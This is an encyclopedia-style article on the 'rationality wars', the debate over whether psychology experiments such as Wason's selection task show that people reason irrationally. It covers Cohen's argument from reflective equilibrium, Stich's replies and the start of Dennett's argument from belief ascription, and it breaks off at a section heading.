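# The rationality wars: whether experiments can show that people are irrational

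## How an experiment is taken to show that people reason badly

The "rationality wars" are a dispute among psychologists and philosophers over whether experiments can show that ordinary people are irrational. Since the early 1970s, psychologists have given volunteers short problems in logic, probability and choice, and have found that most people get many of them wrong, usually in the same way. Some writers concluded that human reasoning is defective. Others replied that the psychologists had worded the problems badly or judged the answers by the wrong standard, and a few philosophers argued that no experiment could support such a conclusion. The dispute also matters in practice because some methods for learning what people value start from their choices and assume that those choices are more or less rational.

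In the early 1970s the Israeli psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman began to publish the findings that led to the research programme known as "heuristics and biases". In 1981 the Oxford philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen asked in the title of a paper whether experiments could demonstrate human irrationality, and he answered that they could not. The American philosopher Daniel Dennett had by then sketched two other arguments for the same conclusion. The philosopher Stephen Stich attacked all three arguments in *Could Man Be an Irrational Animal?* (1985) and returned to the subject in a 1990 book. From 1991 the German psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer disputed the findings on different grounds, using his own experiments, and in 1996 he debated Kahneman and Tversky in a journal. Richard Samuels, Stich and Michael Bishop named the dispute "the rationality wars" in a 2002 paper that proposed to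 end it.

### Terms

A norm is a rule for how people ought to reason, and it determines which answer to a problem counts as correct. One simple norm from probability theory is that two things together are never more probable than either alone. Psychologists in this field mostly take their norms from logic, probability theory and decision theory (the mathematical theory of choice under uncertainty). The philosopher Edward Stein gave the name "Standard Picture" to the view behind this practice, that to be rational is to reason by principles based on those theories. In *Rationality and Psychology*, Samuels and Stich (2004) think that most researchers adopt this view tacitly and seldom argue for it.

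To call people irrational is to compare how they reason with how they should reason. In *Reason and Rationality*, Samuels, Stich and Faucher (1999) treat describing how people reason, working out how they should reason, and comparing the two as separate projects. Separating them helps because a psychologist can describe people's reasoning perfectly and still judge it wrongly if she has the wrong norm.

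A heuristic is a mental shortcut that gives an answer without the full calculation. A bias, or cognitive illusion, is a systematic departure of judgment from a norm. Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants, asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, and then asked for an estimate. Participants who saw the number 65 gave a median estimate of 45%, and those who saw 10 gave 25%. The bias is the shift of the whole group's estimates towards a number that participants could see was random, which one person's bad guess would not show. The heuristic that would explain this shift is to start from whatever number is at hand and adjust it, but not far enough.

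The distinction between competence and performance comes from linguistics. Noam Chomsky proposed that speakers have an internal grammar of their language, which is their competence. Their performance is what they say, including slips of the tongue and unfinished sentences. In reasoning, competence is the underlying ability, and performance is what a person does on a particular occasion, with lapses of memory and attention. Someone who adds up a long column of numbers wrongly at midnight may still be able to add.

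Psychologists also rely on the everyday practice of explaining behaviour by ascribing beliefs and desires, as when we say that a man took his umbrella because he believed it would rain and wanted to stay dry. When they report that a participant drew a bad inference, they ascribe to him a belief about what the problem was, a belief about its answer and, normally, a wish to get it right.

### Six steps from an answer to a verdict

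An experimenter ends a session with only a set of answers. She has to take six steps to get from those answers to a conclusion about human reason.

1. She records an answer.
2. She assumes that the participant understood the question as she meant it. (What a participant takes the question to mean is called his construal.)
3. She applies a norm that fixes the right answer, and finds that the recorded answer differs.
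4. She finds that the error is regular. Many people make the same one, so it is not a slip.
5. She puts the error down to competence: people lack the ability to reason correctly about this kind of problem.
6. She extends the result to life outside the laboratory.

A critic needs to refute only one of these steps. An experiment can support some of them much better than others. Recording an answer and counting how often it recurs are ordinary laboratory work, but choosing the norm is not obviously an experimental matter, and philosophers entered the argument over that choice.

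### Wason's selection task

The psychologist Peter Wason published the selection task in 1966, and it became the most studied problem in the psychology of reasoning. The participant sees four cards showing, say, E, K, 4 and 7, and knows that each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The experimenter states the rule that if a card has a vowel on one side, then it has an even number on the other. The participant is asked to pick only the cards that must be turned over to find out whether the rule is true of these four.

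The right choice is E and 7. Only a card with a vowel on one side and an odd number on the other could make the rule false. The E might have an odd number on its back, and the 7 might have a vowel, so one has to check both. The K can be left alone, since the rule does not concern consonants. People tend to get the 4 wrong. A vowel on its back would fit the rule and a consonant would be irrelevant, so nothing there could make the rule false.

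Very few people see this. *Natural and contrived experience in a reasoning problem* (Wason and Shapiro, 1971) pooled four early experiments that used abstract material, with 128 students in total. Of these, 59 chose the equivalent of E and 4, 42 chose E alone, 9 chose E, 4 and 7, and only 5 chose the correct pair. The other 13 made some other selection. (Stich reports the 5 out of 128 as the result of a single group.) Later participants did somewhat better. *The Wason Selection Task* (Ragni, Kola and Johnson-Laird, 2017) collected 104 experiments with abstract rules and found that the correct pair made up 19% of responses when only the four standard selections were counted. The comparable figure for Wason's early students is about 4%.

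Stich holds that the students "clearly understand the conditions of the problem" and defend their wrong answers vigorously. Wason and Shapiro were less sure that the students understood it. They suggested that students may have treated the four cards as a sample from a larger pack and asked themselves whether the rule was likely to hold in general. Someone asking that question looks for cases that confirm the rule, and may never think of the 7. Some participants' accounts of their own thinking suggested the same.

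Students may also misread "if" as "if and only if", so that even numbers also require vowels. Wason and Shapiro asked twelve students to name values for the hidden side of a card that would make a rule true or false, and a third of them consistently read the rule this way at first. This misreading cannot explain much of the error, because anyone who makes it should turn over all four cards, and hardly anyone does. In one large experiment that Ragni and colleagues reanalysed, only 19 of 351 participants did so. The possibility that students were reasoning about a larger pack is harder to dismiss. The instructions did say that the rule applied only to these four cards, so these students would have missed or disregarded an instruction, but misjudging the scope of a question is a different failing from being unable to reason about it.

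The norm here looks very secure, since by elementary logic "if p then q" is false when p holds and q does not. But applying it to this task also assumes something about what a person who tests a rule should be trying to do. *Rational Analysis of the Selection Task* (Oaksford and Chater, 1994) traces that assumption to the philosopher of science Karl Popper, who held that experiments can refute general laws but never confirm them, so scientists should only run experiments that might refute. Oaksford and Chater's own account starts from a different aim, which is to choose the most informative evidence about a rule. Someone who wants to know whether a rare food causes a rare rash will sensibly examine people who ate the food, and then people who have the rash. She will not begin with the millions who have no rash, although any one of them might have eaten the food. These three groups correspond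 to the E, the 4 and the 7, so the most common "wrong" answer, E and 4, now looks like a reasonable policy. For four cards on a table, however, the logical answer still seems to stand.

No one seriously disputes that people make this error regularly. A participant can choose among sixteen combinations of cards, counting none and all, and 101 of the 128 students chose one of two wrong ones. People still make the error when the wording and design change, and even after correction, to a degree that surprised the experimenters. Wason and his colleague Philip Johnson-Laird used a version in which a mask covers half of each card and the question is whether every card with a circle on the left has a circle on the right. Many participants said that they needed to see only the hidden half of the card with a circle on its left. The experimenter then asked them to unmask that card, which fitted the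 rule, and the card with no circle on its right, which turned out to have a circle on its left. Many participants agreed that this last card made the rule false but still insisted that they had not needed to see it.

### Competence, and the stamped envelopes

Wason and Shapiro's first experiment makes it harder to believe that people who persist in the wrong answer simply lack the ability to reason correctly. Before attempting the selection task, 24 undergraduates practised on 24 cards. Half of them turned over each card and judged whether it made the rule true or false. The other half had to name a value for the back of each card that would make the rule true or false. Afterwards, 2of the 12 who had only judged the cards solved the task, against 5 of the 12 who had named values, a difference too small to be statistically significant. During practice, the students who only judged the cards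 had made few errors, deviating from the expected pattern in 1.4% of their judgments. That pattern counts a vowel with an odd number as false, so they could recognise a counterexample when they saw one, but most did not look for one in the selection task.

Wason and Shapiro thought that people might have trouble generating the possibilities, not recognising the solution. A defender of human reason can therefore call the error a lapse in performance. A pessimist will answer that thinking of what could go wrong is a large part of being able to test a rule. The experiment doesn't settle which of them is right, because they disagree about what counts as a lapse and what counts as a lack of ability.

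People did much better in some experiments with realistic material, which complicates matters further. In the same paper Wason and Shapiro gave 16 students a rule about an experimenter's travels, such as "Every time I go to Manchester I travel by car", with cards that showed towns and means of transport. Ten solved it, compared with 2 of 16 who had letters and numbers. In 1972 Johnson-Laird, Paolo Legrenzi and Maria Sonino Legrenzi found a higher success rate when they asked participants to imagine being postal workers who had to check the rule "If a letter is sealed, then it has a 5d stamp on it" (5d is five old pence). The envelopes to turn over are the sealed one, which might have too cheap a stamp, and the one with the cheaper stamp, which might be sealed. Stich reports that 22 of 24 participants got this right. *Pragmatic Reasoning Schemas* (Cheng and Holyoak, 1985) gives the success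 rate in the same study as 81%, against 15% for the same people on a card version. The two figures presumably differ because repeated attempts were counted differently, but the effect is very large on either.

The two versions have the same logical form, yet nearly everyone succeeds with envelopes and nearly everyone fails with letters. The success is strange if people lack the rule of logic that the task calls for, and the failure is strange if they have it. One explanation is that people have the rule but abstract material makes it hard to apply. Another is that they never had a general rule of logic and rely on something more specific, such as knowledge of how regulations work and how people dodge them.

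Later experiments give some support to the more local reading, though they also make the 22 out of 24 less impressive. Psychology in Action's *Psychology Classics* points out that Britain then charged less to carry unsealed mail, so participants may have remembered what a postal clerk looks for instead of working it out. Richard Griggs and James Cox tried the problem on American students, who had no experience of such a rule, and found no such benefit. But familiarity is not the whole explanation. Ragni and colleagues note that some rules about what people may or must do, such as that beer drinkers must be over 19, help participants whether or not they know the rule. In 80 experiments with rules of this kind, the correct pair made up 64% of the standard selections. In 44 experiments with everyday rules of other kinds, like the one about Manchester, it made up only 29%, which suggests that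 Wason and Shapiro's ten out of sixteen was high by chance.

The 64% also needs qualifying. A participant who checks drinkers or envelopes usually assumes that the rule is in force and looks for someone who breaks it. With the letters and numbers, he has to find out whether the rule is true. The gap between the scores is therefore partly due to the difference between the tasks, and doesn't straightforwardly show that people use an ability in one case and fail to use it in the other.

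Ragni and colleagues count at least fifteen distinct theories of the selection task after half a century of this work, a number they call embarrassing for cognitive science. It is also a problem for anyone who wants to infer a defect of competence from a regular error. That inference requires an account of how people come to choose the wrong card, and there are still many competing accounts.

This case gives even weaker support for conclusions about life outside the laboratory. Nobody's welfare depends on vowels and even numbers, and people do well on some problems that resemble real life. Other studies give pessimists better evidence. Staff and students at Harvard Medical School, given a problem about a diagnostic test, often ignored how rare the disease was. When people say they are completely certain of their answers to hard factual questions, they are typically right only about 80% of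 the time, and neither warnings nor cash prizes eliminate this overconfidence. Physicians and even CIA analysts show it just as undergraduates do. These findings cover professionals, but they still come mostly from test questions. Samuels and colleagues say that researchers have "occasionally" demonstrated the same patterns outside the laboratory, and that those findings are more alarming.

### What the errors were for, and who objects to what

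Kahneman and Tversky wanted to learn about mental processes from the errors they produce, much as students of vision use optical illusions to learn how normal sight works, and not to prove that people are irrational. A peculiar and predictable mistake is more informative than a correct answer because fewer processes could have led to it. For example, most people judge that a woman named Linda is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which suggests that they are judging how well she fits a stereotype and not how probable anything is. Errors used in this way are a tool, and it would not matter much if they were rare. But readers remembered the mistakes, and Kahneman and Tversky themselves remarked that the method had become a significant part of the message. By 1975 two other psychologists, Richard Nisbett and Eugene Borgida, were writing of "bleak implications" for human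 rationality.

The conclusion about human reasoning gets bleaker as one accepts more of the six steps. Samuels and Stich begin with a modest claim, that people's intuitive judgments on many problems regularly deviate from the appropriate norms. A further claim is that heuristics explain many of these deviations. Neither claim implies that people are incapable of doing better. The pessimistic claim is that ordinary people lack the competence to reason correctly about many kinds of problem and have only normatively dubious heuristics to rely on. Much of the quarrel concerns this last claim, which the recorded answers support least directly.

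Cohen accepts that people make many sorts of mistakes but denies that any of them should be attributed to competence. He argues that the norms of reasoning themselves rest on ordinary people's intuitions, so the competence behind those intuitions cannot fall short of the norms. Dennett's first argument concerns how we ascribe beliefs. If we can make sense of a creature's beliefs only by treating it as rational, then a psychologist who says that a participant understood the question perfectly but drew an irrational conclusion from it has given an incoherent description. His second argument, which other writers share, is that natural selection would have eliminated bad reasoners. This argument also opposes the charge of defective competence, but it relies on considerations from outside the laboratory.

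If any of these arguments is sound, no experiment, past or future, can show that people reason badly. This broad reach makes the arguments attractive but also suspect, since it is odd to learn so much about people without observing them. Stich aims to refute all three and so keep the question open to experiment. Rysiew (2008), in *Rationality Disputes*, reports a consensus that none of them obviously succeeds.

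Gigerenzer disputes the norms by which Kahneman and Tversky judged particular answers, and the assumption that participants understood particular questions as intended. He also doubts that a shortcut that fails on an artificial problem is a bad one to use in real situations. Objections like these must be justified separately for each experiment, and an experiment can refute them.

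## Cohen's argument that human reasoning sets its own standard

Cohen published his argument in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* in 1981, and the paper was reprinted as Cohen (2008), *Can Human Irrationality Be Experimentally Demonstrated?* Psychologists report that ordinary people make serious and regular errors in logic and in judging probabilities. But Cohen points out that some of the students who make these errors later help run the institutions of modern civilisation, and that people could not even drive cars unless they judged uncertainty fairly accurately. He thinks that earlier decades may have overrated human reasoning and that psychologists now risk underrating it.

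These observations do little to settle whether people are rational, since a person can judge gaps in traffic well and still misinterpret a medical test result. Cohen's main argument is about where the norms of reasoning come from and does not rely on this evidence.

### Norms and competence from the same intuitions

If someone asks what justifies an inference, we can point to a rule of logic, but they may then ask what justifies the rule. The American philosopher Nelson Goodman answered in the 1950s that rules and inferences justify each other. We drop a rule if it leads to an inference we are unwilling to accept, and we reject an inference if it breaks a rule we are unwilling to change. Goodman admitted that this looks circular, but he thought agreement between rules and inferences was all the justification anyone needed. John Rawls, who used the same method in ethics, called this state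 of agreement "reflective equilibrium".

Cohen takes over this method and makes ordinary people's intuitions its raw material. By intuitions he means "immediate and untutored inclinations" to judge that something is so, for example that one statement follows from another. His argument, which Stich quotes at length, comes to this:

1. The evidence for a norm of reasoning consists of people's intuitions about particular inferences. A norm is justified if it belongs to the simplest set of principles that fits most of those intuitions.
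2. A theory of reasoning competence describes people's ability to form these intuitions. One builds it from the same intuitions and simplifies them in the same way.
3. The theory of norms and the theory of competence therefore contain the same principles.
4. So people's competence always agrees with the norms, and when someone breaks a norm the fault lies in performance.

The principles need to fit only most of the intuitions, and Cohen tolerates scattered exceptions much as physicists tolerate small departures from the ideal gas laws. Cohen also concludes that experimenters need not work on a theory of reasoning competence, because philosophers and logicians produce one as a by-product when they work out the norms. If people turned out to have a different competence, he argues, their intuitions would differ too, and this would be a reason to revise the norms.

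Cohen bases his argument on an analogy with grammar. A linguist describing English asks speakers which sentences sound right. They accept "The dogs are barking" and reject "The dogs is barking", and she looks for the simplest rules that fit most such judgments. She doesn't change the rules whenever a speaker stumbles. Most people can't understand "The mouse the cat the dog chased bit died" on first hearing, but the rule that allows "The mouse the cat bit died" also allows the longer sentence, so she attributes their difficulty to memory. It would be absurd for her to conclude that native speakers in general have a defective grasp of their own language, because their judgments determine its rules. Cohen thinks that a psychologist who finds a defect in the reasoning competence of normal people has made the same kind of mistake.

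### Four ways to reclassify an experiment

If competence is never at fault, experiments that seem to reveal a faulty competence must reveal something else. Cohen sorts them into four kinds.

Some experiments, such as Wason's selection task, produce genuine cognitive illusions. Participants who turn over the 4 are wrong, but on Cohen's view the task misleads them even though they have the ability to reason correctly, just as a stick in water looks bent to people with good eyesight. The high scores on the version with stamped envelopes fit this reading, but they fit others too.

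Other experiments test education or intelligence. One quiz question, from *Justification and the Psychology of Human Reasoning* (Stich and Nisbett 1980), is how tall children will be on average if their father is taller than 94% of men and their mother is taller than 94% of women. The children will tend to be closer to average height than their parents, because the heights of parents and children are only imperfectly correlated. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. Most people instead expect the children to be about as far above average as their parents. On Cohen's view, someone who has never heard of regression to the mean lacks a piece of mathematical knowledge, which nobody calls irrational.

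In a third kind of experiment, the psychologist has a sound norm but misapplies it. Suppose a gambler has watched twenty throws of a die without a six and says that a six is nearly certain by the next throw. A psychologist may accuse him of the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a result becomes more likely the longer it fails to appear. If the die is fair, the chance of a six on the next throw is still one in six. But the gambler may mean the chance of at least one six in 21 throws. Before the first throw, this was 1 − (5/6)²¹, or about 98%, so he would be right about the question he had in mind.

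Finally, the experimenter may use the wrong norm. Cohen thought, for example, that the psychologists had used the wrong kind of probability in a well-known problem in which a witness identifies the colour of a taxicab.

Cohen accepts that participants make real errors in the illusions and the tests of education, and he resists only the fifth of the six steps, which attributes the error to competence. In the other two kinds, he denies that the participant made an error, so he disputes how the psychologist read the answer or chose the norm. These complaints do not rely on his general argument, since a person could reject all four numbered claims above and still think that a particular experimenter had used the wrong norm.

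The problem with Cohen's scheme is that it can accommodate any result. Linguists who attribute a mistake to performance usually have some independent evidence. For example, people can work out the sentence about the mouse if they have time and a pencil, as we would expect if memory were the problem. But Wason's participants had all the cards in front of them, and many kept defending their choice after seeing the card that refuted it. A lapse in performance could perhaps be that persistent, but Cohen would need to say what kind of lapse it was, and his argument gives him no way to find out.

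### Intuitions as evidence, and a bad rule that might pass

Cohen denies that a theory of norms is about intuitions, just as physics is not about meter readings although physicists rely on them. He leaves open what the norms are about. The comparison is risky for him because meters can be wrong. If a factory makes a batch of thermometers that all read two degrees too high, a physicist corrects the readings, whereas someone describing the thermometers has to include the fault. If intuitions are evidence in this sense, a whole population's intuitions might be systematically misleading. The right norms would then correct for this fault, but an accurate description of people's competence would have to include it.

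Cohen could avoid this by saying that justification consists in agreement with people's intuitions, so the intuitions cannot be wrong about what is justified. Stich (1988), in *Reflective Equilibrium, Analytic Epistemology and the Problem of Cognitive Diversity*, separates the two readings and thinks Goodman probably meant the stronger one. But the stronger reading has its own weakness, which is that any rule that passes the test of reflective equilibrium is justified, however bad it looks.

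Before Cohen's paper appeared, Stich and Nisbett had raised an objection to Goodman that also applies to Cohen, which is that people may accept bad rules of inference even on reflection. Their main example is the gambler's fallacy. Many people bet in accordance with it, and Stich and Nisbett saw no reason to think that these people would reject the rule if someone spelled it out. The logician Henry Coppée even endorsed it in an 1874 textbook, writing that if a face of a die has not appeared in very many throws, "the chances of its coming up are stronger and stronger". He added that its appearance draws nearer with each throw that fails to produce it, which rules out the charitable reading that he meant the chance over the whole series.

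Another of their examples concerns quack cures. Psychologists gave participants figures like these:

| | Cured | Not cured |
|---|---|---|
| Treated | 581 | 83 |
| Not treated | 287 | 41 |

Many participants concluded that the treatment worked. Some pointed to the 581 people who had taken it and recovered, and others added that only 83 had taken it and not recovered. But the recovery rate was 87.5% for both treated and untreated patients, so the figures were no evidence that the treatment worked. The participants were also willing to endorse the rule behind their answer, roughly that if B often follows A, then A makes B more likely.

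This evidence shows that people accept some bad rules when asked. Reflective equilibrium also requires that they would still accept the rules after comparing them with their other beliefs. Stich and Nisbett concede that they have less evidence for this, and that people often give up the gambler's fallacy after a short conversation. When asked whether past throws have any causal effect on future ones, they say no, and then cannot explain how the chances could change.

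Stich and Nisbett reply that people can be taught bad rules as well as good ones. They gave a few people who rejected the gambler's fallacy an argument for it. A fair coin, they said, must give roughly equal numbers of heads and tails in the long run, so a run of heads has to be followed by some excess of tails. The argument is wrong. After ten heads in a row, a further thousand tosses will on average give 500 heads and 500 tails, which makes 510 heads in 1,010 tosses, or 50.5%. The proportion approaches a half without any extra tails. But the argument sounds plausible, and it made some of these people wonder. Stich and Nisbett stopped there "for obvious moral reasons", so they never found out whether anyone would have accepted the fallacy. They suspect that an undergraduate who hadn't studied statistics would often give in to a professor.

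This is anecdotal, and a follower of Cohen could fairly ask for a proper experiment. But he would be conceding that the gambler's fallacy might survive reflection, and Stich argued in 1988 that this possibility is enough to refute Cohen's claim that no experiment could reveal a defective competence. Hardly anyone would say that a gambler who kept the fallacy after reflection was justified in using it. One can insist that the rule is justified for him, but Stich knew of nobody who had defended this view in print, though he had heard people do so in conversation.

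### Second thoughts

Kahneman and Tversky each wrote a commentary on the 1981 paper. Kahneman asked in his title who should be the arbiter of our intuitions, which is a good question because a single person's intuitions often conflict. For example, people who break a rule of probability in an experiment often accept the rule on reflection.

Someone may make the usual judgment about Linda the bank teller and then agree that two things together are never more probable than either alone. These two intuitions cannot both be right. Anyone working out the norms of probability will keep the rule and discard the judgment about Linda, even if most people share it. A psychologist who wants to describe how people form intuitions cannot discard the judgment, because she has to explain it. The two theorists use the same data differently, which Cohen's second premise rules out.

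Cohen can reasonably answer that people who accept the rule as soon as they reflect presumably had the competence all along, and that their judgment about Linda was a slip. The evidence of second thoughts helps him in one respect, since it suggests that psychologists do not impose their norms from outside. He could say something similar about regression to the mean. Mathematicians derive it from principles that most people would accept, so people's competence may contain those principles even if they have never worked out what follows from them.

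This answer, however, depends on what counts as ideal conditions. Cohen describes competence as an ability that is "uniformly operative under ideal conditions and often under others". If ideal conditions include having a psychologist explain the rule, people will turn out to be competent at nearly anything they can be taught. A beginner at chess will agree that he overlooked a checkmate once somebody shows it to him, but he does not have a master's competence. The pessimists were talking about what people have to rely on when nobody is there to correct them, so saying that people would agree with the correction does not answer them. It also matters which people change their minds and in which direction, and Keith Stanovich and Richard West later collected data on this.

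### Different people, different competences

Cohen's argument also depends on all normal people having the same reasoning competence, an assumption he hardly defends. Linguists don't assume this about grammar. A French speaker and a Korean speaker have very different linguistic competences, and Stich adds that even an Oxford don and a crofter in Shetland differ to some extent. If reasoning is like grammar, we should expect reasoning competence to vary somewhat too. The only reason Stich could find in Cohen's work for expecting no variation is a brief suggestion that reasoning competence may be innate. Stich replied in 1985 that nothing supported this suggestion, and in 1988 he pointed out that innate traits can also vary, as blood types do.

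Linguists can accept variation between languages because they do not ask which language is correct. But if two people have different reasoning competences, Cohen's method will produce two sets of norms, which raises the question of which set is right. Cohen could say that each person's norms are right for that person. Stich finds this absurd in his 1981 commentary, "Inferential competence: Right you are, if you think you are". He argues that when a stupid inference agrees with someone's competence, we conclude that the competence is stupid too.

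Alternatively, Cohen could let the competence shared by the majority set the standard. But people may have so many different competences that no majority shares one. Even where there is a majority, we do not always treat it as correct. For example, most people seem to ignore regression to the mean when they make predictions, and we do not infer that they are right to ignore it.

It is less clear that people's competences differ much. In 1985 Stich thought that the experiments made this "extremely plausible", but different scores on the same problem may come from differences in attention or schooling, which Cohen would count as performance or education. By 1988 Stich described the evidence on cultural differences as fragmentary and very difficult to interpret. This uncertainty weakens Cohen's position more than Stich's, because Cohen wanted to reach his conclusion without experiments, and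 whether people share one competence is an experimental question.

### Experts, wider theories and results

If ordinary intuitions do not settle the norms of reasoning, the intuitions of experts might. Stich and Nisbett considered this option first. On this proposal, a rule is justified if it is in reflective equilibrium for the recognised experts, so a gambler in Las Vegas can ask a statistician instead of relying on his own reflection. The proposal counts the gambler's fallacy as a mistake, as most of us want, and it fits the way educated people defer to authorities on a disputed painting or the cause of a plane crash.

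Stich and Nisbett called the proposal that "justified" means "accepted by the experts" almost right, but they replaced it because of an objection from the philosopher Allan Gibbard. Someone who says, "The experts reject this rule, but I have thought about it and they are wrong," may be foolish, but he isn't contradicting himself, as he would be if the proposal were correct. So they proposed that to call a rule justified is to say that it agrees with the reflective practice of whichever people the *speaker* thinks appropriate. They accepted that some disputes about justification would then have no rational resolution and that social power, personal style or historical accident would decide them.

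This is a problem for anyone who wants to show that people are irrational, because if two sides defer to different authorities, the psychologist's verdict means only that her participants disagree with the people she trusts. In 1985 Stich nevertheless used a version of the expert standard to defend the psychologists, comparing people's poor performance in statistics with the poor performance one would expect from laypeople in physics. He found the comparison hopeful, because if competence is largely acquired, education can improve it, whereas a defect in an innate competence would be permanent.

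Three years later he also rejected the expert standard, because an ideology could lead a community of experts to endorse crazy rules, and a group might take a charismatic guru for its expert. Experts also disagree with one another. In the 1983 commentaries on Cohen's paper, the philosopher Isaac Levi asked "Who commits the base rate fallacy?", a question that would be pointless if all competent judges agreed on the answer.

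A different remedy is to require agreement among more of a person's beliefs. In narrow reflective equilibrium, which Goodman described and Cohen uses, a person adjusts rules of inference and judgments about particular inferences to fit each other. In wide reflective equilibrium, which Rawls introduced and Norman Daniels developed, the rules must also fit the person's other convictions, for example about meaning, knowledge or psychology. Some mathematicians, for instance, have given up standard rules of logic because of their views about what we can know.

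Wide equilibrium is probably the better account of how people justify norms, but it weakens Cohen's argument. A person's theory of meaning may rightly affect which logic she defends, but it need not affect how she or anyone else reasons in everyday life. Stein (1994), in *Rationality and Reflective Equilibrium*, finds Cohen's argument appealing at first but concludes that it does not establish that people are rational, and the difference between narrow and wide equilibrium is central to his case. If norms depend on philosophical and scientific theories while competence is whatever psychologists find it to be, the two need not coincide. Paul Thagard had objected to Cohen on related grounds in 1982. He thought that a description of how people infer could only be a starting point for working out norms, which also required considering what reasoning is for.

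Stich does not think that wide equilibrium solves the problem of justification either. Many people hold outlandish philosophical views, and if these can influence which rules they accept, some bad rules will count as justified. It is also very hard to tell whether anyone is in wide equilibrium, because one would have to know what a person would believe after thinking through all her views about knowledge and reality.

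Stich's deeper objection is to testing rules against our concept of justification. People may have acquired that concept from their culture, just as they acquired their habits of reasoning. He cites work by Barry Hallen and J. O. Sodipo, who report that the Yoruba of West Africa separate what a person has witnessed from what he has inferred or heard from others, rather than knowledge from mere true belief. Most of our scientific knowledge would fall into the lesser Yoruba category. Agreement between a culture's reasoning habits and its own concepts, whether ours or the Yoruba's, does not show how anyone should reason. Stich suggests asking instead whether a way of reasoning gets people things they value, such as true beliefs, accurate predictions or happiness. By that test the gambler's fallacy is a bad rule because it gives false predictions and loses money. More recently, Schurz and Hertwig's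 *Cognitive Success* develops an account of rationality based on consequences, as an alternative to norms that rest on intuition.

Reasoning differs from grammar in a way that matters more than any variation between people. Nothing outside a language makes its rules of agreement succeed or fail, whereas dice and diseases behave as they do regardless of anyone's intuitions. A person who predicts them badly will suffer for it even if everyone around him approves of his reasoning.

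### The later exchanges, and what is left of the argument

Cohen defended his position for more than a decade. He answered the first commentators in "Are there any a priori constraints on the study of rationality?" (1981), and the journal printed a second round in 1983. Adler, in *The Rationality of the (Lay) Scientist* (1983), hoped for a reconciliation. Christopher Jepson, David Krantz and Nisbett asked whether inductive reasoning is a competence or a skill. This is a serious question for Cohen because people differ in their skills and improve them with practice. Kahneman and Tversky contributed "Can irrationality be intelligently discussed?" Cohen responded with *The Controversy about Irrationality* (1983) and a note, "Can irrationality be discussed accurately?" (1984). Taylor, in *Cohen on Cognitive Competence* (1987), reversed Cohen's original title by asking whether philosophers could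 demonstrate human *rationality*. Cohen replied to Taylor and, in 1994, to Stein.

Cohen's original argument includes only one reply, which is that if people's competence conflicted with the norms, that would be a reason to change the norms. This works when people's intuitions agree and nothing else bears on the matter. When intuitions conflict, or when a rule people use keeps leading to failed predictions, we often keep the norm and conclude that people are reasoning badly. For example, statisticians did not abandon regression to the mean when they learned that most people find it strange.

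So Cohen's second premise, that we derive norms and competence from the same intuitions in the same way, fails most clearly. People may all share a single competence, but Cohen gives too little support for this assumption. A weaker version of his first premise is harder to dismiss. A proof in probability theory starts from axioms that someone has to find acceptable. Even Stich's appeal to results depends on people agreeing that certain results are worth having. Every defence of a norm probably relies on human judgment at some point, but these judgments need not be immediate and untutored, and people can revise them after studying the subject.

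A psychologist who takes her norm from a textbook needs a reason to think it applies to the problem she has set. She needs evidence before she calls an error a lack of competence, because more time, different wording or a little training might remove the error. Cohen's charges that experimenters misread answers and used the wrong norms are also unresolved.

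## The argument that anyone with beliefs must be rational

Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, starts from the beliefs that a psychologist ascribes to her participants, whereas Cohen argued from the source of the norms. The psychologist has to work out those beliefs from what participants say and do, and Dennett thinks she can do so only by assuming that they are rational.

### How behaviour shows what someone believes

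If a man stands under a tree, we can conclude that he thinks it is raining only if we assume that he wants to stay dry. We can also conclude that he wants to stay dry, but only if we assume he thinks the tree will shelter him. Asking him helps only if he wants to tell us the truth. As Dennett says, behaviour is evidence for a belief only on some assumption about the person's desires, and vice versa. The man's behaviour even fits the theory that he longs to get wet, knows he would get wet in the open, and stays under the tree anyway. We ignore that theory because we assume that people generally do what makes sense given their beliefs and desires.

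The same difficulty arises with speech. Gozzano (1999), in *Davidson on Rationality and Irrationality*, quotes the American philosopher Donald Davidson as saying that we cannot interpret what people say without knowing what they believe, and cannot find out what they believe before we know what they mean. Someone who meets an unknown language has to work out both at once. Davidson's solution, the principle of charity, is to assume that the speakers are largely consistent and correct. He took the principle from W. V. Quine, who had also taught Dennett. Quine imagined a linguist whose informants accept sentences of the form "q ka bu q". If she translates "ka" as "and" and "bu" as "not", her informants keep asserting contradictions, and Quine thought she should conclude that her translation is wrong.

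A psychologist is in a similar position when a participant gives an absurd answer. The participant may have reasoned badly, or the psychologist may be wrong about what he took the question to mean. Under the principle of charity, she should suspect her own reading first. This is sensible advice, and it would have kept someone from accusing Cohen's gambler of a fallacy when he was thinking about all 21 throws. But she can follow it and still conclude that the participant made a mistake. Charity would rule out that conclusion only if a reading on which he reasons well were always available and always better than one on which he makes a mistake.

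### A man who says that he is bald and not bald

Suppose a man says, "I'm bald and I'm not bald." He probably means that he has no hair on top but some at the sides, and we can ask him. If he insists that he means "bald" in the same sense both times, we may wonder whether he is joking, has misspoken, or is learning English and thinks that "not" adds emphasis. To accept any of these readings, we have to doubt something other than his logic, such as his sincerity or his command of the language. We can also check them, because a learner who misunderstands "not" will misuse it in other sentences, and someone who is joking will usually stop.

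If none of these readings survives, we might conclude that he has contradictory beliefs. Davidson (2004), in *Problems of Rationality*, distinguishes two ways this could be true. The man could believe that he is bald and also, separately, believe that he is not. He might avoid mirrors and buy hats, yet sincerely tell his friends that his hair is as thick as ever. Davidson thinks this does happen, because the man never puts the two beliefs together. Or the man could believe the single proposition that he is bald and not bald. Davidson thinks that nobody can believe this while recognizing it as a contradiction, and that nothing a person said or did would be good enough evidence that he believed it. Even if the man sincerely asserted it, Davidson would look for another reading of his words.

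Dennett takes a stricter view. He thinks we cannot stably hold either that the man is rational and cannot mean what he says, or that he means it and has an irrational set of beliefs. He says there is "no coherent Intentional description of such an impasse", meaning no coherent description in terms of beliefs and desires. He applies this to anyone who contradicts himself or keeps a belief despite strong evidence against it, and so to many participants in experiments on reasoning.

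Some participants in Wason's masked version of the selection task agreed that a card made the rule false but insisted that they had not needed to see it. On Davidson's view, they could hold both beliefs without connecting them, and a psychologist could report a failure of reasoning, whereas on Dennett's view the psychologist would have nothing coherent to report.

### Why Dennett thinks belief talk breaks down

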